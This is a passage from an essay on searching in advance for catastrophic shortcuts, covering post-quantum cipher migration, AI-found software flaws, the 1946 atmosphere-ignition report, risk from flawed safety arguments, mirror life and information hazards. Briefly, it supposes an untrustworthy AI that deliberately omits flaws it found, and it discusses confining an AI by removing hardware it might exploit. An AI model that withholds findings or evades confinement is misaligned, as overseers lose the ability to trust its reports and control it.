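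NIST published its timetable for retiring the old methods on 27 October 2026. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that after 2030 organisations may use them only at their own risk, and after 2035 NIST's rules will forbid them. The most sensitive federal systems must change sooner, by the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish the most urgent work by 1 January 2031. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set a deadline of 2029 for themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*.

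Many organisations are still at the first step of the procedure. An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that agencies had not fully identified their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). Some of those systems will be hard to repair, because many devices check the signature on each software update using a method the manufacturer built into the hardware. Their owners may have to replace the whole device.

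### An AI tests the replacement

The new standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA also rely on an assumption, that certain problems about lattices are hard to solve. These lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of this mathematics. According to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, Anthropic said that the method posed no practical threat, but that the company was now somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run.

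Outside experts were calmer. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said that running the method against lattice ciphers would take an unrealistic amount of computing power. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no better attack on the two standards themselves. The experts advised organisations to continue switching from RSA to lattice ciphers, because quantum computers could break it with far fewer resources.

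Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* lists the instructions, which resemble the procedure above. Operators should inventory the cryptography they depend on, start with the parts that are hardest to update, and buy equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run different ciphers later. If operators can change ciphers quickly, they can repair their systems even if nobody knows in advance which assumption will fail.

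Another precaution is to use two ciphers together, so that an attacker has to break both. If each has a 5 per cent chance of failing within twenty years, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25 per cent, but independence is hard to achieve. Many organisations combine a new lattice method with an old one, which protects them if somebody finds a way to break the lattice method on an ordinary computer, but not against a quantum computer that could break both. A backup based on different mathematics would help more, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* notes that NIST chose one in 2025. It is called HQC and relies on error-correcting codes instead of lattices.

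### AI systems as searchers for defenders

Software is easier to repair than hardware, and AI systems have already found many flaws in it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies and software maintainers before any general release, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own code. This head start is useful only if they can repair the flaws they find. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Repair lagged behind discovery even in the competition, and in ordinary use people also have to install each repair.

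Defenders also need to know how many flaws the search has missed. Planting some, as DARPA did, gives one estimate. Another comes from a method that biologists use to count animals. If one system finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists, the total number is roughly

n₁ × n₂ / m

If one list has 40 flaws, the other has 30, and 20 appear on both, the estimated total is 60. Together the two systems have found 50 different flaws, so about ten remain. This estimate is too low if both systems overlook the same kinds of flaw, which is likely if their developers trained them in similar ways. It fails completely if a system deliberately leaves flaws off its list. People can easily check that a reported flaw is real, but they have no comparable way to check that an untrustworthy AI has reported everything it found.

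### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known search of this kind began in 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested at a meeting in Berkeley that an atomic bomb might make the nitrogen in the air fuse. The energy from each fusion could heat more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. As Wiescher and Langanke describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Hans Bethe soon judged this very unlikely, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

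Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote the 1946 report mentioned earlier, which was secret at the time. A fire in the air can spread only if fusion produces heat faster than the hot air loses it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays as they pass close to nuclei, and cold air is transparent enough to let the X-rays escape. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that fusion happened at a very high rate and that each fusion released the greatest possible amount of heat.

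The losses still exceeded the gains by a factor of thousands at lower temperatures, but by a factor of only about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees. The physicists also argued that air would have to reach that temperature throughout a ball more than 100 metres across, which was far beyond any bomb then planned. In a ball that large, escaping X-rays would also take extra energy from the hot electrons. A nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

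The 1946 report left open the distant possibility of some more complicated kind of burning. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found a lower rate than the one in the report. One effect that the report had left out did occur, though it was nothing like a fire. Neutrons from later bomb tests turned enough nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14 to double the isotope's share in the atmosphere in the 1960s.

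The method was excellent, but the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, a year before the written report and several years before the measurements. A careful search has to be finished before the dangerous experiment is run to be of much use.

According to a popular story, the physicists put the danger at three in a million. The figure comes from an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

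### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the calculation is sound. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg show why this matters for very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a safety review calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, we think a catastrophe is still unlikely, again one in a thousand. The total is

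10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

or about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reviewers refined their calculation until it gave exactly zero, the total would fall only from 1.001 to 1.000 in a million.

The chance that a flaw gets past reviewers may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also give the example of an influential analysis that put the risk of a dangerous strangelet from the RHIC collider below two in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent.

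Allowing for a flawed argument can enormously increase the smallest risk estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Mangano, who helped assess the LHC, once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Even if the argument had only a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw meant only a one in a million chance of disaster, the total risk would be 10^-10, which is 10^30 times as large as 10^-40.

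Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three types, because people catch them in different ways. A theory can be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age without knowing about radioactivity. A model can leave out something that the theory covers, as the designers of Castle Bravo did with lithium-7. A calculation can contain a mistake, such as the mix-up between imperial and metric units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, and repeating the calculation catches only this last type.

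Independent arguments are more helpful. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's arguments were partly independent, because a mistake about how readily nitrogen fuses would not have affected their argument about how much air a bomb could heat. Ord and colleagues also recommend setting a team that tries to show the danger is real against one that tries to assess it objectively.

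The formula's weakest point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody knows. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom, for example, corrected for the selection effect in the collider reviews and still found a very low risk. Someone can also make almost any act, even dropping a pencil, appear to have a one in a million chance of ending the world by assuming a one in a thousand chance that the safety argument fails and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. We should therefore rely on the formula only where someone can describe a plausible way for the disaster to happen.

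### Mirror life

Some assumptions are too dangerous to test. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror-image bacteria. People, animals and plants evolved defences against organisms with molecules of the usual handedness, and the scientists feared that many of these defences would fail against mirror bacteria. Nobody could yet make such an organism, and the scientists expected it to take at least a decade.

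Several of the researchers had been interested in building mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody build them unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders not support the work. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as longer-lasting drugs.

In 2025 researchers discussed the warning at a conference at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and at later meetings elsewhere. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life. The main disagreement since then has been about which research to restrict, because some of the machinery a mirror cell would need is also useful for making drugs.

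The warning about mirror bacteria came while they were still easy to restrict, because nobody had a product to sell or an organism to protect, and no country had a lead to lose. People couldn't have waited to fix the problem later, since nobody can update the immune systems of every animal and plant. But the warning also made the possible danger known to anyone who would want to build mirror bacteria to do harm.

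### When a search makes things worse

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Searching for dangerous shortcuts deliberately creates such hazards, but a simple calculation shows when the search can still be worthwhile.

Suppose a flaw exists, and an attacker has probability a of finding and exploiting it without our help. We search and find it with probability d. If we find it, there is a probability l that it leaks and someone exploits it before we can make a repair. The chance of harm is then

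d × l + (1 − d) × a

compared with a if we had not searched. The search therefore reduces the danger if l is smaller than a. With a = 0.3, d = 0.5 and l = 0.05, the chance of harm falls from 30 per cent to 17.5 per cent.

If nobody can repair the flaw or restrict what an attacker needs, finding it doesn't protect anyone. The chance of harm becomes

a + d × l × (1 − a)

which is always higher than a if there is any chance of a leak. With the same numbers, it rises to 31.75 per cent. Defenders should therefore ask what they could do about a discovery before they look for it. This favours searching software and ciphers over searching for new pathogens.

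Keeping l small is difficult. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten encryption* points out that attackers could steal newly discovered ways of breaking ciphers from the AI companies that find them. A hint can also be enough for others to work out a dangerous method. Nielsen recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor once said one way to make a nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. After a book quoted him, at least two people worked out plausible designs, but they couldn't build a bomb because governments control the fissile material. When Nielsen published his talk in 2026, he took out a section on dangerous viruses, although everything in it was already public.

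People can sometimes test an assumption without revealing why it matters. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge, said they were not told directly why anyone wanted the numbers. People can also prove that a flaw exists without describing it. For example, someone who claims to have a fast way to factor numbers can prove it by factoring one that a sceptic chooses. Defenders can often announce a repair while keeping the attack secret, though attackers may then study the repair to work out what it fixes.

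### Would a superintelligence simply search further?

A superintelligence could find shortcuts that people and weaker AI systems had missed. Its advantage would come more from better judgement than from extra computing power, and nobody can say how large it would be. A search by people therefore can't show that a defence is safe from a superintelligence.

Searching in advance can still make an attack harder. If defenders have fixed the flaws that are easy to find, an AI at an early stage has to use more computing power, money or time to find another, and its operators have more chances to notice. People can also stop relying on an assumption without foreseeing a method of attack. The library decided to keep the remaining diaries on paper without imagining every way to break a cipher. A laboratory that confines an AI could similarly remove a computer's radio and loudspeaker without knowing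 how the AI might use them.

Defenders can also search with AI systems nearly as capable as the one they fear, as the maintainers who used Claude Mythos Preview did. This works best if defenders get the strongest systems first and act quickly. Nielsen doubts they will act quickly, because society usually defends itself only as fast as its institutions change. For example, NIST published the first standards for the new ciphers thirty years after Shor's discovery, and the old methods will remain in use for years.

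### Laws of nature can't be patched

Searching for dangerous shortcuts in advance is a procedure borrowed from computer security, where an update can fix the flaws that people find. The most serious objection to it is that if physics permits a cheap and easy way to cause a catastrophe, no update can remove it. A repair has to change something people control, such as a program, a building, a vaccine supply or the sale of a material.

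People have long lived with one such danger, fire. Nobody can change the chemistry that lets wood burn, so builders use fire-resistant materials, inspectors enforce codes, and alarms detect smoke early. Nielsen observes that we don't deal with the danger by making matches safe. According to Nielsen, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. If someone discovered a cheap way to enrich uranium, governments would similarly have to guard the uranium itself, which is much harder to hide than an idea but is found in many countries.

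Restriction fails for recipes that need only common materials and can't feasibly be defended against. Nielsen thinks the only protection from these may be to stop developing the branch of science that leads to them, as the scientists who warned about mirror life proposed for that research. This requires someone to recognise the branch early enough and everyone capable of pursuing it to agree to stop. A search can help only with recognising the branch.

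### Is it better not to build such a system?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. If they succeeded, nobody would need to defend against shortcuts that only a superintelligence could find. On this view, searching for shortcuts in advance takes skilled people away from the more important task. It could also give false reassurance if a company pointed to a long list of repaired flaws as evidence that its next system was safe to build.

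The concern about reassurance is justified, because a list of repairs is little evidence of what remains. The concern about skilled people is weaker, since cryptographers, software maintainers and biologists mostly can't negotiate or enforce a ban. Much of the search would be worth doing even if nobody ever built a superintelligence, because spies are already collecting encrypted messages and criminals can use today's AI systems to find flaws in software.

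A search could strengthen the case for stopping. The scientists who warned about mirror life persuaded many colleagues by naming an assumption that nobody could safely test or repair. If the search showed that the safety of a powerful AI system depended on several such assumptions, governments would have a more specific reason to delay the system than a general fear of what it might discover.
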